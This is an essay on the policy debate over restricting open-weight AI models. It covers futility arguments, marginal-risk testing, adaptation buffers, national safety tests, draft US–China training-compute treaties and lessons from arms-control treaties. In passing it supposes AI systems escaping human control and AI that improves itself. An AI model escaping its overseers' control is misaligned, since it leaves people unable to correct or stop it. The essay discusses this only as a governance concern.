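Kapoor and Narayanan argue that any attempt to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would face "constant erosion". In their view, AI has no bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear weapon, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a ban working, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and perhaps eventually the movements of researchers. American officials once tried to control encryption software in a similar way but later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

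Others emphasise the harm to competition. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and proprietary models lets defensive tools spread widely, and that governments should drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. According to an article in Just Security, most universities, start-ups and governments can't afford to build a leading model, so if American companies stopped publishing theirs, these users would probably build on Chinese ones instead.

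Many companies agree. In the summer of 2026, when the US Treasury secretary said sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table", Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, Lawfare reported. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells the chips these models run on, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

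Restrictions can also affect many more people than intended. The American directive on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 required a licence only for foreign users, but Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Those were closed models, which are much easier to control than published ones.

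The futility argument is weakest where it infers that a ban won't help because it will leak. In the illustrative example, a ban that leaks 1 per cent removes nearly all the risk when q is low. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

The best reply from opponents of a restriction is that the leakage rate would keep rising. American demand for CFC-12 shrank every year as old cars were scrapped, which made the ban easier to enforce, but the cost of reproducing a given AI capability falls every year. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, makes this argument in detail in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes controls on the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any time, from controls on a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

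Frontier systems keep needing more computing power, so governments can monitor them by watching a few huge data centres. But a fixed capability may need one of the world's best computing clusters at first, and often runs on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of ordinary soil. This is a persuasive argument against permanently banning a fixed capability, but a much weaker one against delaying it.

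### Judging a model by the risk it adds

A second position is to judge a release by what researchers call marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a new open model adds very little risk if it only offers capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

OpenAI used this reasoning before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained a version of the model to be as harmful as possible, tested it, and decided it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available. On one test of practical knowledge about biological threats, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek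 and Moonshot did about as well.

But the best models on that test, open and closed, also came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The release seemed to add little risk partly because other companies had already published models that were nearly as good. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls this kind of baseline a moving target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large one. For example, if each release raised the risk by 5 per cent, twenty releases would raise it by about 165 per cent.

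Blocking the twentieth release would not undo the other nineteen, which is a good reason not to treat one developer's late release as a disaster. But it doesn't justify measuring marginal risk from a new baseline each time. Regulators could fix the baseline at a particular date and measure the total increase in risk since then.

A rule's effect also depends on which models it uses for comparison. An open model may be more dangerous than an equally capable closed one, because its developer can't watch for suspicious users or cut them off. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. In December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one, so such a rule would rarely apply.

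Even a well-chosen baseline is hard to use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

### Using a restriction to buy time

Toner wants defenders to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between the first private model with a dangerous capability and the first public one. During that time, defenders know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks, or help power companies prepare for new kinds of hacking. Governments could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or getting better at predicting which capabilities are coming.

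Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who develops and gets AI would become harder as the number of developers grew, and that society should also reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that the buffer starts to help the public only when a laboratory tells the government what its model can do.

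In advanced hacking, the open model GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Mythos Preview by about five months. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but hospitals and small local governments often can't install the fixes that fast, and preparing for a new disease takes longer still. So a delay of a few months probably helps much more against hacking than against biological attacks.

Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation would be enough. They write that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers so heavily that no affordable defence works. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may first have a period when they can use AI to break into systems that nobody has yet secured.

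Toner concedes much of this. She writes that her approach might fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control. But she argues that defenders will need the same preparations whenever a capability spreads, and that a permanent ban would be worse. Governments may not make those preparations, though. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also want more spending on defence, admit that the US government has a poor record on this kind of work.

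### Testing new models and leaving old ones alone

Several proposals accept that published models cannot be recalled and focus on future ones. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt them from the safety requirements that closed models face. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In some high-risk fields, only verified users might get the weights.

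According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), US senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

A test can become a ban if nearly every open model fails it. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a rule that every powerful model must have permanent ones might have this effect. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that both companies opposed such bans in July 2026. But Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, while OpenAI and Google signed the industry's letter a few days late.

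Regulators could avoid that outcome by testing what a model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and blocking it only if it proves too dangerous. Weak models would pass without any safeguards. The harder objection is that a national test binds only one country's developers. Even a perfect ban on Chinese releases would have set downloaders back by only about 12 weeks in December 2026, and a test limited to American companies would achieve less while Chinese models stayed available.

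Some people would stop the most advanced AI development and leave open models unrestricted. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself, and that today's open models aren't capable enough to do this and the people who have them lack the computing power. The writer supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress that would pause advanced AI development, and discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

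Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that even a model that is useless for attacks is dangerous to spread if it can help with AI research. More groups could then work at the frontier, they argue, and a pause would need the agreement of all of them. How serious this is depends mostly on how many chips those groups have. A group with a good AI research assistant but only a few dozen chips still can't train a leading model, unless the assistant helps it find a way to do so with far fewer chips.

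### Limiting training by treaty

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to new large training runs. Members would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored building.

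By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the proposed limit, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using those with published weights. They would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train existing models further, since training on that scale takes a lot of computing power.

Leakage through the permitted small clusters seems tolerable at first, but would grow as training needs less computation. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about ten weeks to reach the limit on further training and nearly two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a small cluster could do in a week what now takes 10²⁴ operations. This is why they also want to ban some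 AI research, though they call that "normally a bad idea".

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes more pessimistic assumptions about enforcement. He supposes that NATO's members and China sign, can't switch off each other's chips, and comply mainly to protect their reputations. He is mostly interested in how such an agreement should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
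|---|---|---|
| Response to violations | Sanctions, surrender of chips, and as a last resort sabotage or military strikes | Mainly loss of reputation |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties of a country that leaves | Give up or disable its large chip clusters | None specified |

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips to catch up and began building, members could leave in time to stay ahead. With a twelve-month notice period, the country might overtake them before they could leave. Scher and colleagues propose sabotaging or bombing such a country's data centre if sanctions fail.

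Five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, which suggests that both Scher and colleagues' plan and Finke's would have problems. A government that left an AI agreement out of fear of a rival would be very unlikely to hand over its chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They suggest either using devices that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips or keeping the chips in third countries. Finke's rules are easier to obey, but they would let a government that feared a rival leave when the limits mattered most.

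Concern for reputation also does little to stop a government from cheating when it has a lot to gain, as Assad's did. If leaders believe that AI will decide who is the strongest military power, their incentives will be more like Assad's than China's in the CFC-11 case.

Military threats would be more frightening, but they are hard to believe against a country with nuclear weapons. The draft would also let the United States or China block a surprise inspection of itself, because these inspections need the consent of the whole executive council and the two countries are its first members. Russia's veto similarly ended the joint investigation in Syria. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by protecting whistleblowers.

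### A US–China standard for open models

In June 2026 Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two AI governance researchers, proposed in The Wire China that American and Chinese experts meet regularly in a technical working group. This much smaller step wouldn't need a treaty, and the group could later produce shared standards for high-risk open-weight models.

They mainly argue that open models are unusually easy to check. Anyone can download the weights and test whether a model meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other or let inspectors into its data centres. Both countries also want open models to succeed, and a serious incident could turn the public in either country against open models. American media had reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups was one of three AI topics scheduled for that spring's summit between Trump and Xi. American and Chinese experts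 have also discussed such misuse in a series of unofficial meetings, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

The drawback is that outsiders can check a model only once it is public, when it is too late to withdraw it. Verification would therefore work by deterring developers, who could be embarrassed or punished for breaking the standard. Developers would still have to do the important tests before release. Loke and Casper also worry that either side could use safety standards against the other in trade disputes. A shared standard would still address the main weakness of national testing, because Chinese and American companies publish most of the leading open models.

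### How people use the treaties in this argument

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons for AI in the history of nuclear weapons. Hatz argues that a comparison can supply useful concepts, or show why a policy that worked once would fail for AI, even though critics often object that the two technologies are too different. Scher and colleagues caution that their many precedents show that a measure is possible, not that it will work.

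The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a leaky ban can still be useful. But it is poor evidence that the world could tolerate a few per cent of leakage from a ban on superintelligence, because ozone loss grows in proportion to emissions, so a small leak does little damage. It is also a bad model for when to restrict AI, because governments first signed the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed them to study the ozone problem but required no cuts. Finke calls ozone depletion "approximately linear" and AI development exponential, and so wants the limits on AI to come first and the rules for lifting them later.

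The Chemical Weapons Convention supports acting before a weapon spreads, because destroying declared stocks left much less for Islamic State to capture. But the rarity of chemical attacks does not show that bans work on armed groups, which could easily get chlorine and mostly preferred bombs. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from the convention and other agreements that strong verification is essential, but the Syrian case suggests that it is not sufficient.

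Wasil and colleagues contrast the chemical weapons ban with the biological weapons ban, which has no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a large scale until defectors exposed it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same case. Since the ban, few governments have claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists can't openly work on them, so the ban probably reduced their importance even though a superpower cheated. This is a fair argument for restrictions that slow a technology down, but a weak one where a single secret programme would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

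The Mine Ban Treaty is the closest match for misuse of downloaded models, since rebels make mines from ordinary materials in places the police can't reach. Even so, the treaty hasn't failed, because most governments that once made mines have stopped. But closing a mine factory reduces the supply of mines, while people who already have copies of an AI model would keep them even if the company that made it closed.
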